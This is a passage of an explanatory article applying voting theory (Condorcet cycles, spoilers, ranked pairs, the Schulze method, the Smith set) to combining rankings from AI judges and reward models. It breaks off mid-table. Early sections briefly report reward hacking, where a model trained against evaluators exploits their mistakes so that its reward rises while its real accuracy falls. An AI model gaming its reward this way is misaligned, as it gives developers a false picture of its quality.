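# Condorcet cycles and spoilers when AI judges and reward models rank responses: what ranked pairs and the Schulze method guarantee

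## What is a spoiler when AI judges rank responses?

In voting theory, a spoiler is a candidate who loses an election but changes who wins by running. A familiar case is the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Bush won by 537 votes, and Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, consider it reasonable to assume that if Nader had dropped out, enough of his voters would have chosen Gore for Gore to win.

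Developers of language models face a similar problem when they have several AI systems rank the same responses and then merge the rankings into one verdict. The AI systems are the voters and the responses are the candidates. A response is a spoiler if it does not win but adding or removing it changes the merged verdict. For two voting rules, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, there are proofs about which additions and removals leave the winner unchanged.

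### Judges, reward models and panels

An AI judge is usually a language model instructed to evaluate text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical instructions, such as scoring a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, or choosing the better of two responses. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists another format, listwise judging, in which the model sees several responses together.

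Developers train a reward model to give each response a numerical score, higher for responses that people would prefer. The training data are usually comparisons by human labelers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which assumes that a labeler prefers response y to response y′ with probability exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and if y scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Reward models differ little from other AI judges for the theory of voting, and here "judge" means any evaluator whose verdicts someone combines.

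The format of the question matters more. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts on a 0–100 scale. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and two responses to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking directly which response was better cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. The judge also captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21.1%. That is a good reason to collect pairwise comparisons, although they can contradict one another in a way that scores cannot.

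A text generator that developers optimize against one fixed evaluator can learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes, because a response that fools one of them gains less from the combined verdict. Judges also vary widely in quality. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and prompted judges whose success rates at picking a correct response differed by up to 37.5%. Weighting them by accuracy, measured using known correct answers, did up to 11.2 percentage points better than a plain average.

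The benefit of using a panel shrinks when its judges tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel carries about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 independent judges. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on nearly every dataset, and more elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, similarly conclude that averaging scores reduces the errors peculiar to each judge but not the error they all share. A guarantee against spoilers applies only to how a system combines verdicts, so it cannot make the verdicts right.

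Combined verdicts have three main uses. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the evaluators rank first. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this as the most prevalent strategy of its kind. On leaderboards, the candidates are whole models, and the list grows whenever a developer enters a new one. In training, the verdict becomes the reward a model learns to increase. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that used the average verdict of four evaluator models as the reward. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but after an initial improvement it kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

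In all these settings, the field, meaning the set of responses that the judges compare on one occasion, is partly a matter of chance. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that an election normally has a fixed list of candidates and voters who can rank all of them, whereas people who supply training data for a reward model see only samples from an unlimited space of texts. A panel choosing among eight responses is closer to the election, since every judge can rank all eight. But the eight are a random draw, and the operator could as easily have generated seven or nine, so if the verdict depends on the presence of a losing response, it depends on the draw.

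### Nine judges and three responses

A small example, which Holliday and Pacuit give for voters and candidates, contains everything needed to define the problem. Nine judges rank three responses, a, b and c:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 3 | a | c | b |
| 4 | c | b | a |

We can find what majorities prefer by comparing two responses at a time and ignoring the third. Response c beats b by 7 to 2, because the three judges in the middle row and the four in the bottom row rank c higher. Response b beats a by 6 to 3, with support from the top and bottom rows. Response a beats c by 5 to 4, with support from the top and middle rows.

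The margin of x over y is the number of judges who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. When it is positive, x beats y.

| Comparison | Judges for the winner | Judges for the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c beats b | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| b beats a | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| a beats c | 5 | 4 | 1 |

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in the field in one-on-one majority votes. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority voting in the 1780s. A voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one is called a Condorcet method. This field has no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer c to b, b to a, and a to c. Such a loop of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle.

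The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. Here it contains all three responses. If the operator added a response d that all nine judges ranked last, a, b and c would each beat d by 9 to 0, and the Smith set would still be a, b and c. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Smith set is that response alone, even if other responses form a cycle below it. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them by a small majority, so the Smith set contains only the fourth.

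Removing b from the nine-judge example turns the top two rows into "a, then c" and the bottom row into "c, then a", so response a wins by 5 to 4. No judge has changed how it ranks a against c, and the margin between them is the same as before.

Holliday and Pacuit argue that c should win when b is present. Each response loses to another head-to-head, but c loses by only 1 vote, while a loses by 3 and b by 5. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also elect c. Under either rule, a would win without b, so b is a spoiler, a losing response whose presence changes which response wins.

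As long as the majority decides between two responses, this field contains a spoiler whichever of the three the rule picks. If the rule picked response a, the spoiler would be c, because without c, response b beats a by 6 to 3. If it picked response b, the spoiler would be a, because without a, response c beats b.

Holliday and Pacuit define spoilers more narrowly. They see nothing to prevent in this example, because a majority prefers b to a, which is a real objection to a. They object only when a would win without b and a majority prefers a to b, yet neither wins once b is added. They call a rule that never allows this immune to spoilers. Their distinction is sound for deciding which changes of winner are hardest to excuse. The broad definition is still a more useful starting point for an evaluation system, because its operator will want to know every way a discarded response can affect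 which response the system keeps.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The usual formal requirement for ruling out spoilers is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the collective order of two responses depends only on how the judges compare those two.

The example shows how a Condorcet method breaks it. Suppose we keep b, but every judge moves it to the bottom of the ranking. Five judges now rank a, c, b and four rank c, a, b. Response a beats c by 5 to 4 and b by 9 to 0, so it is the Condorcet winner and any Condorcet method must put it first. With the original rankings, ranked pairs and the Schulze method put c first. The collective order of a and c has flipped, although all nine judges compare a and c as before.

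The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions. The rule must accept any coherent rankings the judges might submit. It must respect unanimity, so that if every judge ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too. No judge can be a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows. The rule must also satisfy IIA. With at least two judges and at least three responses, no rule that always produces a consistent collective ranking meets all four conditions.

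A method that gives up one condition can satisfy the others. Deciding every pair by majority satisfies IIA, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but the result may be a loop instead of a ranking, as in the nine-judge example. Copying one chosen judge's ranking also satisfies IIA, but it makes that judge a dictator in Arrow's sense. An operator who relies on a single consistent judge therefore avoids spoilers but loses the other judges' input.

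Arrow's theorem implies that spoilers must be possible for some set of rankings, but not that they are common or that all rules are equally prone to them. Anyone combining several judges' rankings therefore needs to know which spoilers a rule can exclude and under what conditions.

### Cycles between judges and cycles within one judge

Each of the nine judges ranks the responses consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different group of judges makes up the majority in each comparison. Three judges are enough to produce a cycle. In the classic example, given by Liu and colleagues, one judge ranks the responses y₁, y₂, y₃, another y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₃, y₁, y₂. Then y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each by two to one. Liu and colleagues also prove that if no pair is tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough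 to tell whether a cycle exists.

A single language model can produce a cycle when it compares responses in pairs. It may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) call this a circular triad in *Can LLMs Rank?* and note that earlier studies have found such contradictions to be common. They measure these contradictions with the coefficient of consistency, a statistic from the study of human judges. It equals 1 − T/T_max, where T is the number of circular triads in one judge's verdicts and T_max is the largest number possible for that many items. For example, five responses form ten triples, of which at most five can be circular, so T_max is 5. A coefficient of 1 means that the verdicts fit a single ranking.

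Consistency in this sense is different from stability. Pokharel and colleagues imagine a judge that draws a ranking at random on each run and uses it to answer every comparison. Its coefficient is always 1, though its rankings are worthless. A judge could also be stable but inconsistent, repeating the same cycle on every run.

An operator can prevent cycles within a single judge's verdicts by asking for a complete ranking, or for scores, instead of separate comparisons. This doesn't prevent cycles that arise when consistent judges disagree with each other. Arrow's theorem covers only this second case, because it assumes that each judge has a coherent ranking. Margins are counts, so a system can compute them from a judge's pairwise verdicts whether or not those verdicts are consistent.

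A reward model's rankings cannot contain a cycle because its scores are numbers, and if a scores higher than b and b higher than c, then a scores higher than c. Liu and colleagues prove that when majority preferences have no ties, some assignment of scores reproduces all of them if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. A single reward model therefore cannot represent a cycle in the majority preferences of the people or judges it is meant to capture.

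Several reward models that disagree can still produce a strict cycle, but it takes at least three. With two models, a beats b only if at least one model scores a higher and neither scores b higher. If a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, both models would have to score a at least as high as b, b at least as high as c, and c at least as high as a. Each model would then give all three responses the same score, so none would beat another. Three models that rank the responses as in the example from Liu and colleagues do produce a cycle.

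## When can a losing response change the winner?

Under a Condorcet method, a losing response can change the winner only if the full set of responses, including the suspected spoiler, has no Condorcet winner. A cycle among weaker responses does no harm. Advocates of these methods often say that spoilers can affect the result only when majority preferences form a cycle, which is nearly right but fails in some cases where two responses tie.

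### Removing losers when there is a Condorcet winner

Suppose response w beats every other response, and the operator removes any number of the losers. The margin between w and each remaining response depends only on how the judges compare those two, so it doesn't change. Response w still beats everything that is left, and a Condorcet method must elect it again, so none of the losers is a spoiler. The argument covers ranked pairs and the Schulze method, since *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) notes that both always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one.

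The proof assumes that removing a response doesn't change how the judges compare the others. This holds if the system deletes the response from stored verdicts. If the system instead asks a language model for a new ranking of the shorter list, the model may compare the remaining responses differently, and then the winner can change under any voting rule.

Voting theorists have proved the same point in studies of manipulation. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005) consider an election organizer who knows every ballot and wants to stop a particular candidate. The rule in their model elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise. They prove that the organizer can never unseat a winner by deleting other candidates. The organizer can still help a favorite win by deleting the candidates who beat it, including any Condorcet winner.

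*New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) studies elections in which candidates decide whether to run. Each candidate has preferences about who wins and likes its own victory best. If a candidate who would beat every other potential candidate head-to-head is running, then under any Condorcet method, no other candidate or group of candidates can get a result they prefer by entering or withdrawing. On a leaderboard that met this condition, a developer could not change which model came first by entering extra models or withdrawing losing ones. The condition is demanding, though, because the top model must beat every other model that anyone might enter.

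### Removing losers when there is no Condorcet winner

When there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, the result always depends on losing responses under any rule that names a single winner and follows the majority when only two responses are left.

Let w be the winner. Since w is not a Condorcet winner, some response x beats it. Suppose we delete the other responses one at a time until only w and x remain. Then x wins, because a majority prefers it to w, so some deletion must have changed the winner. The first deletion to do so removed a losing response, because w was still winning until then and was never deleted. That losing response was a spoiler in the field just before its deletion.

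That field may be smaller than the original one. In the nine-judge example, c beats b, b beats a and a narrowly beats c. If we add a response b′ that every judge ranks immediately below b, ranked pairs and the Schulze method still elect c. Removing either b or b′ alone leaves c the winner, because the other still beats a and loses to c. Removing a also leaves c the winner, because c beats both remaining responses. But if the operator removes both b and b′, a wins. An operator who tests a result by leaving out one response at a time would therefore miss that c's win depends on having b or b′ in the field.

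The proof applies to any rule that reduces to a majority vote when only two responses remain, whether or not the rule is a Condorcet method. Plurality voting, where the response with the most first places wins, is one example. If there is no Condorcet winner, some removal of losing responses will change the winner whichever of these rules is used, though the rules differ in which removals do so.

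A field without tied pairs and without a Condorcet winner always contains a cycle. Every response in it loses to another, so from any response we can keep moving to one that beats it. Because the field is finite, this path must eventually return to a response it has already passed. Removing losers can change the winner under a Condorcet method only if the field has no Condorcet winner, so the common claim that this requires a cycle is correct when there are no ties.

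### What a new response can do

A response that is the Condorcet winner now can still lose under ranked pairs or the Schulze method when another response is added. In the nine-judge example, a is the Condorcet winner when a and c are the only responses, but both methods elect c once b is added. When checking whether b is a spoiler, we should look for a Condorcet winner among all three responses, and here there is none.

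It is possible to say exactly which newcomers are dangerous. Suppose w is the Condorcet winner, a response r arrives, and no pair is tied. There are three cases:

- If w beats r, then w is still the Condorcet winner and still wins.
- If r beats every response, r is the new Condorcet winner. The result has changed, but r is not a spoiler because it won.
- If r beats w but loses to some other response z, there is a cycle, because w beats z, z beats r and r beats w.

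Only in the third case can r be a spoiler, and whether it is one depends on how the rule resolves the cycle.

An operator who has a Condorcet winner can therefore compare a new response with that winner first. If the current winner beats it, the result doesn't change and no more comparisons are needed. Otherwise, the operator has to compare the new response with the others too. Finding an addition that does damage is also easy, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove for their organizer, because a Condorcet winner loses that status if it fails to beat even one added candidate.

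Suppose a best-of-n system generates eight responses and one of them is a Condorcet winner. That response would also have won in any smaller set of the eight that included it, but adding a ninth response could change the winner.

### Tied pairs and harmless cycles

When some pairs of responses tie, there may be no Condorcet winner even without a cycle. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an example with four voters, restated here with judges and responses. Two judges rank x first, z second and y third, and the other two rank y first, x second and z third. All four prefer x to z, but y ties 2 to 2 with both x and z, so there is no cycle and no response beats both of the others.

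Response z can be a spoiler in this field even though there is no cycle. The Copeland rule is a Condorcet method that elects the response with the most head-to-head victories. Here x has one victory and the others have none, so x wins. Without z, x and y tie, and a tie-breaking rule that favors y makes y the winner. Under the Schulze method, x and y tie for first place with or without z, so a fixed tie-breaking order picks the same response both times. A panel with an odd number of judges avoids the problem if every judge must choose one response in every comparison.

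A cycle can also occur without affecting the winner. If the operator adds a response d to the nine-judge example and every judge ranks it first, a, b and c still form a cycle. But d beats all three, so it wins under any Condorcet method, and it still wins if the operator removes any of the others. An operator who wants to know whether a result depends on losing responses should therefore look for a Condorcet winner rather than just count cycles.

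Liu and colleagues study a model in which each judge builds a ranking by drawing one response after another, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. With at least three judges, the chance that a field has no cycles shrinks exponentially as the number of responses n grows. The chance that it has a Condorcet winner falls much more slowly, provided that the weights stay within fixed bounds. For three judges it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many responses means about half the chance. For nine judges it falls roughly as n to the power −0.8. In a large field under this model, a Condorcet winner will therefore usually have cycles among the responses it beats. A Condorcet winner would be more likely than these rates suggest if the judges agreed strongly about quality. But when their rankings contain much randomness, generating more responses for best-of-n tends to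 make a Condorcet winner less likely.

All of these results assume a fixed panel of judges. Removing a judge can create a cycle. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, two voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b. Candidate a beats b by 3 to 1 and ties with c. If one of the first two voters leaves, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

### Rules that can pass over the Condorcet winner

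A Condorcet winner protects the result only if the rule is certain to elect it. Holliday and Pacuit illustrate this with a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, in which 100 voters rank a Republican r, a Democrat d and a Progressive p:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | r | d | p |
| 29 | d | p | r |
| 34 | p | d | r |

The Democrat is the Condorcet winner, beating the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37. The Progressive also beats the Republican by 63 to 37, so there is no cycle.

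Burlington used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers that candidate's ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats. The Democrat has 29 first places and is eliminated first. Those 29 ballots go to the Progressive, who then defeats the Republican by 63 to 37. Without the Republican, the Democrat defeats the Progressive by 66 to 34, so the Republican is a spoiler. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect the Democrat with or without the Republican.

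Plurality voting has a different spoiler here, the Progressive. The Republican wins with 37 first places, but without the Progressive, the Democrat would win by 63 to 37.

Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House also had a spoiler. According to *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022), Mary Peltola won under instant-runoff voting, but removing Sarah Palin would have made Nick Begich the winner. Begich beat each of the others head-to-head. The paper lists only two earlier documented cases in American instant-runoff elections, one of them Burlington, so spoilers like this seem uncommon in those elections.

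An evaluation system has the same weakness if it asks each judge only for a favorite response or drops the least popular response each round. Adding or removing a losing response may then change the winner, even when the head-to-head majorities put the responses in a single clear order.

### Rankings that cannot produce a cycle

Some patterns of preference rule out cycles however many responses there are. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the responses can be arranged along a line so that each judge's liking falls with each step away from their favorite, in either direction.

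Length could produce such a pattern. Suppose five judges care only about length and rank responses of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. Their favorites are the responses of 50, 100, 200, 200 and 800 words. The middle favorite, 200 words, is the Condorcet winner. The three judges whose favorites are 200 words or longer prefer it to any shorter response, and the four whose favorites are 200 words or shorter prefer it to any longer one. This result is the median voter theorem, which holds for any odd number of judges with single-peaked rankings.

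Single-peakedness also prevents cycles lower down the order, and Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Take three responses with y between x and z on the line. No judge can rank y last of the three, because the response on the opposite side of y from the judge's favorite is farther away and ranks below y. Suppose the three formed a cycle. Then y would lose to one of the other two, say x, and x would lose to z. More than half of the judges would prefer x to y, and more than half would prefer z to x, so at least one judge would hold both preferences. That judge would rank z first, x second and y last, which is impossible.

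The proof also gives a quick way to rule out a single-peaked field. In such a field, only the responses at the two ends of the line can come last in anyone's ranking. In the nine-judge example, two judges put c last, three put b last and four put a last, so no arrangement along a line can fit their rankings.

Adding a losing response would also leave the winner unchanged if the number of judges were odd and all the responses a system might generate could be arranged on one line, with every judge ranking responses lower the further they lay from that judge's favorite in either direction. Every possible set of responses would then have a Condorcet winner, so a new response could change the result under a Condorcet method only by winning.

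In 1966, the economist Amartya Sen introduced a weaker condition that prevents cycles when the number of judges is odd. It requires that no three judges rank any three responses in the rotating pattern of the classic three-judge cycle. The nine-judge example contains this pattern because its three rows are rotations of one another.

### Judges who weigh several qualities

Most evaluations involve more than one quality, so there may be no single line on which to place the responses. Elkind and colleagues define a version of single-peakedness for several dimensions and prove that every possible set of rankings satisfies it for up to four responses in two dimensions and up to 16 in three. Some of these sets produce cycles, so meeting the condition no longer rules out a cycle.

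Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how several qualities can produce a cycle. They treat the measurements in a benchmark as voters and the language models as candidates. On questions about formal logic, three measurements ranked three models as follows:

| Measurement | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
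| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. If three judges each ranked the models by a different one of these qualities, their majority preferences would form the same cycle.

When Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three accuracy and efficiency measurements, they found cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. Conflicting criteria can therefore easily produce a cycle somewhere among the 23 models, but this figure doesn't measure how often the leading model was part of one. Cycles are also far from universal. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measurements, about 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. An operator can therefore check from the rankings whether a particular set of criteria is safe.

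The same conflict can arise inside one judge. *ELSPR* (2025) describes evaluator models comparing answers to an open-ended question when one answer is the most rigorous, another the most vivid and another the richest in content. A model that weights different qualities in different comparisons can prefer each answer to the next in a loop. According to the paper, loops can also arise when responses are almost equally good, because the model may not detect small differences that add up over several comparisons.

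If cycles come from random mistakes, it makes sense to remove them and recover the underlying ranking. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) presents a method for this, but its guarantees hold only if most cycles are errors and a true ranking exists. The paper acknowledges that conflicts between criteria such as accuracy and creativity can produce genuine cycles, and that its method may then discard valid preferences.

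Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random mistakes alone could explain models' inconsistent choices. They had seven open-weight models make repeated pairwise choices on four tasks, such as which of two cities has more people and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model had one underlying ranking plus independent noise. If it picked x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it would pick x over z at least as often as it made the more frequent of those two choices. The models departed from this pattern by more than noise could explain, even when the wording of the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed.

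A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. A mixture cannot explain every departure from the pattern, because Gemma 4 31B also departed from it on tasks where the best fit contained only one ranking. Still, when a model switches between rankings, its repeated samples are like votes from judges who disagree, so taking the majority in each comparison can produce a cycle.

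## How do ranked pairs and the Schulze method resolve a cycle, and which spoilers do they exclude?

Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both resolve a cycle by overriding its weaker majority preferences. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced ranked pairs in 1987, and Markus Schulze proposed his method in 1997. In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018, last updated October 2026), Schulze counts more than 200 organizations that use his method, including the Debian software project, which adopted it in 2003.

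Both methods use only the margins between responses, and in the nine-judge example both produce the ranking c, b, a. With more responses, they can choose different winners, and a response may be a spoiler under one method but not the other.

### Ranked pairs step by step

Ranked pairs builds a ranking one majority preference at a time:

1. List all the majority preferences, with the largest margin first.
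2. Go down the list and accept each preference unless it would close a cycle with those already accepted. If it would, skip it.
3. Read the ranking off the accepted preferences. The response at the top wins.

A preference for x over y closes a cycle exactly when the accepted preferences already contain a chain from y to x. So if no pair is tied, the accepted preferences order every two responses, either directly or through a chain.

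In the nine-judge example, the list is c over b (margin 5), b over a (3) and a over c (1). Ranked pairs accepts c over b and then b over a. Those two results already put c above a, so the method skips a over c. The ranking is c, b, a, so c wins.

### The Schulze method step by step

The Schulze method compares responses using paths. A path from x to y is a chain of majority preferences that starts at x, ends at y and visits no response twice. A path's strength is the smallest margin along it. If there is no path from x to y, we count the strength as zero.

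Response x ranks above y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path from y to x. A response wins if no other response ranks above it. In the nine-judge example, the strongest paths are:

| Responses | Strongest path from the first to the second | Strength | Strongest path back | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and b | c → b | 5 | b → a → c | 1 |
| c and a | c → b → a | 3 | a → c | 1 |
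| b and a | b → a | 3 | a → c → b | 1 |

Response c ranks first, b second and a third. A majority of one prefers a to c, but the path from c through b to a has strength 3 and overrides it.

These comparisons cannot themselves form a cycle. Let P(x, y) be the strength of the strongest path from x to y. Joining a path from x to y with a path from y to z gives a path from x to z, so P(x, z) is at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z). Suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z, but x does not rank above z. Then P(z, x) is at least P(x, z), and so at least the smaller of P(x, y) and P(y, z).

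- If P(x, y) is the smaller, going from y through z to x gives a path at least as strong as P(x, y). Then x could not rank above y.
- If P(y, z) is the smaller, going from z through x to y gives a path at least as strong as P(y, z). Then y could not rank above z.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so x must rank above z. It follows that there is always at least one winner.

Schulze computes all the path strengths with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. It starts with a table P, where P(x, y) is the margin of x over y if x beats y, and zero otherwise. Then, for each response i in turn, it looks at every ordered pair of other responses j and k. The path from j to k through i is as strong as the smaller of P(j, i) and P(i, k). If that value is larger than P(j, k), it replaces P(j, k) in the table.

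In the nine-judge example, using a as the stopover raises the b-to-c entry from 0 to 1. Using b raises the c-to-a entry from 0 to 3, and using c raises the a-to-b entry from 0 to 1, which completes the table. Schulze warns that the outermost loop must run over the stopovers, because otherwise a single pass may miss some of the strongest paths.

With n responses, the procedure makes n(n − 1)(n − 2) checks, so its running time grows with the cube of n. Eight responses need 336 checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Collecting the verdicts takes far more computation. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so a panel of five judges that compares every pair separately makes 140 comparisons.

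### A field where the two methods disagree

One of Schulze's examples, restated here with 21 judges and responses p, q, r and s, has these rankings:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | p | r | s | q |
| 2 | q | p | s | r |
| 4 | r | s | q | p |
| 4 | s | q | p | r |
| 3 | s | r | q | p |

The majority preferences, from the largest margin down, are s over q (17), r over q (9), p over r (7), q over p (5), r over s (3) and s over p (1).

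Ranked pairs first accepts the three largest majorities. It skips q over p, which would create a cycle with p over r and r over q. It then accepts r over s and skips s over p, which would create a cycle with p over r and r over s. The final ranking is p, r, s, q, so p wins.

Under the Schulze method, s wins. The path from s through q to p has strength 5, while the strongest path back, from p through r to s, has strength 3. Response s also ranks above r by 5 to 3 and above q by 17 to 3. The full ranking is s, p, r, q.

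The methods disagree because the path from s to p uses the preference for q over p, which ranked pairs skipped. Both results are defensible. Response p loses to q by 5 and to s by 1, while s loses only to r, by 3.

### Responses outside the Smith set

Under both ranked pairs and the Schulze method, adding or removing a response outside the Smith set does not change the winner. This guarantee against spoilers is called independence of Smith-dominated alternatives. Holliday and Pacuit prove it for Split Cycle, a related voting rule, and the main step of their proof also works for these two methods.

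By definition, every response in the Smith set beats every response outside it, so no majority prefers a response outside the set to one inside it. A chain of majority preferences can therefore leave the Smith set but never return to it.

Suppose x and y are insiders and x beats y. Ranked pairs skips this preference only if the preferences it has already accepted contain a chain from y to x. That chain cannot pass through an outsider, because no outsider beats an insider and so the chain could not return to x. Outsiders also don't affect the order in which the method considers preferences among insiders, so it accepts and skips the same ones with or without outsiders. It also accepts every preference for an insider over an outsider, because skipping one would require a chain from the outsider back to the insider. So all the insiders rank above all the outsiders, and the insiders' order depends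 only on the margins between them.

In the Schulze method, every path between two insiders stays inside the Smith set, so outsiders can't change its strength. Every insider has a path to every outsider, but no outsider has a path to an insider, so every insider ranks above every outsider. Again, the winner depends only on the margins between insiders.

Any spoiler must therefore belong to the Smith set of the field that includes it. The guarantee extends the protection of having a Condorcet winner to fields where the top responses form a cycle. It also lets an operator remove all responses outside the Smith set at once without changing the winner.

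An outsider doesn't have to be an obviously bad response. Suppose we add a response d to the nine-judge example, and the four judges who prefer c to b and b to a put d first, while the other five put it last:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b | a | c | d |
| 3 | a | c | b | d |
| 4 | d | c | b | a |

Response d now has the most first places, so it would win under plurality voting. But a, b and c each beat it by 5 to 4, so it is outside the Smith set. Ranked pairs accepts c over b and b over a as before. Whatever order it takes the remaining four preferences in, each with a margin of 1, ranked pairs skips a over c and accepts the three preferences over d. Under the Schulze method, no path starts at d, because d beats nothing. Both methods rank the responses c, b, a, d, and c wins with or without d.

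The Smith set is easy to find. The response with the most head-to-head victories always belongs to it, because each member beats every response outside the set, while a response outside can beat only others outside. We start with that response, add every response it fails to beat, then add every response that one of those fails to beat, and continue until there is nothing left to add.

When a new response arrives, the operator can first compare it with the members of the current Smith set. If all of them beat it, it is an outsider and the winner stays the same. Otherwise it joins the Smith set, and former outsiders may join too, as c does when b is added to a and c in the nine-judge example.

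The guarantee protects less when the Smith set is large. Holliday and Pacuit estimated its average size for a very large electorate in which every ranking is equally likely:

| Candidates | Average size of the Smith set |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 4.68 |
| 20 | 13.55 |
| 30 | 22.94 |

On average, more than half of the candidates are outsiders when there are eight, but fewer than a quarter are when there are 30. Judges who agree about quality more often than chance would leave smaller Smith sets, so best-of-n selection should have a larger share of outsiders than these figures suggest.

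### Which members of the Smith set can be spoilers?

Even when every response is in the Smith set, the response that ranked pairs places last is never a spoiler. Every accepted preference agrees with the final ranking, so none puts the last response above another. A chain of accepted preferences between two other responses therefore can't pass through it. If the operator removes it, ranked pairs still accepts and skips the same preferences among the others, so their order doesn't change. The operator can then keep removing whichever response is last without changing the winner.

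This explains why b is the only spoiler in the nine-judge example. Response c wins and a is last, so removing a does not change the winner. After adding a response, an operator can also check where ranked pairs places it. If it is last, it cannot have changed the winner.

The Schulze method does not have this property. In the 21-judge example, both methods rank q last. Without q, the remaining preferences are p over r (7), r over s (3) and s over p (1), and both methods elect p. With q included, ranked pairs still elects p but the Schulze method elects s, so q is a spoiler under the Schulze method despite ranking last.

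Schulze proves a weaker guarantee for his method. If a response wins, we can remove at least one of the others and it will still win. To find one we can remove, we use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to find the strongest paths from the winner to all the other responses. These paths form a tree, and we can remove any response at the end of a branch. The winner's paths to the remaining responses keep their strength because none of them passed through the removed response, and the paths back to the winner can only become weaker.

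In the 21-judge example, the strongest paths from s form a single branch, s → q → p → r, so r, at the end, can be removed safely. Repeating this step eventually leaves only the winner, so a safe order of removal always exists, but it may not start with the lowest-ranked response. An operator who wants to discard weak responses one at a time is better off with ranked pairs.

### Losing newcomers that displace a response that beats them

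Neither method is immune to spoilers in Holliday and Pacuit's narrower sense. Adding a response that doesn't win can make the previous winner lose, even when a majority prefers that winner to the added response.

This can't happen with three responses and no tied pairs. If a wins against the only other response and also beats the newcomer, then a is the Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit's example for ranked pairs has five responses, which are unrelated to those in the nine-judge example:

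| Preference | Margin | Without e | With e |
|---|---|---|---|
| c over e | 17 | | accept |
| e over b | 15 | | accept |
| a over b | 13 | accept | accept |
| b over c | 11 | accept | skip |
| c over d | 9 | accept | accept |
| d over a | 7 | skip | accept |
| e over d | 5 | | accept |
| a over e | 3 | | skip |
| d over b | 1 | skip | accept |
| c over a | 1 | skip | accept |

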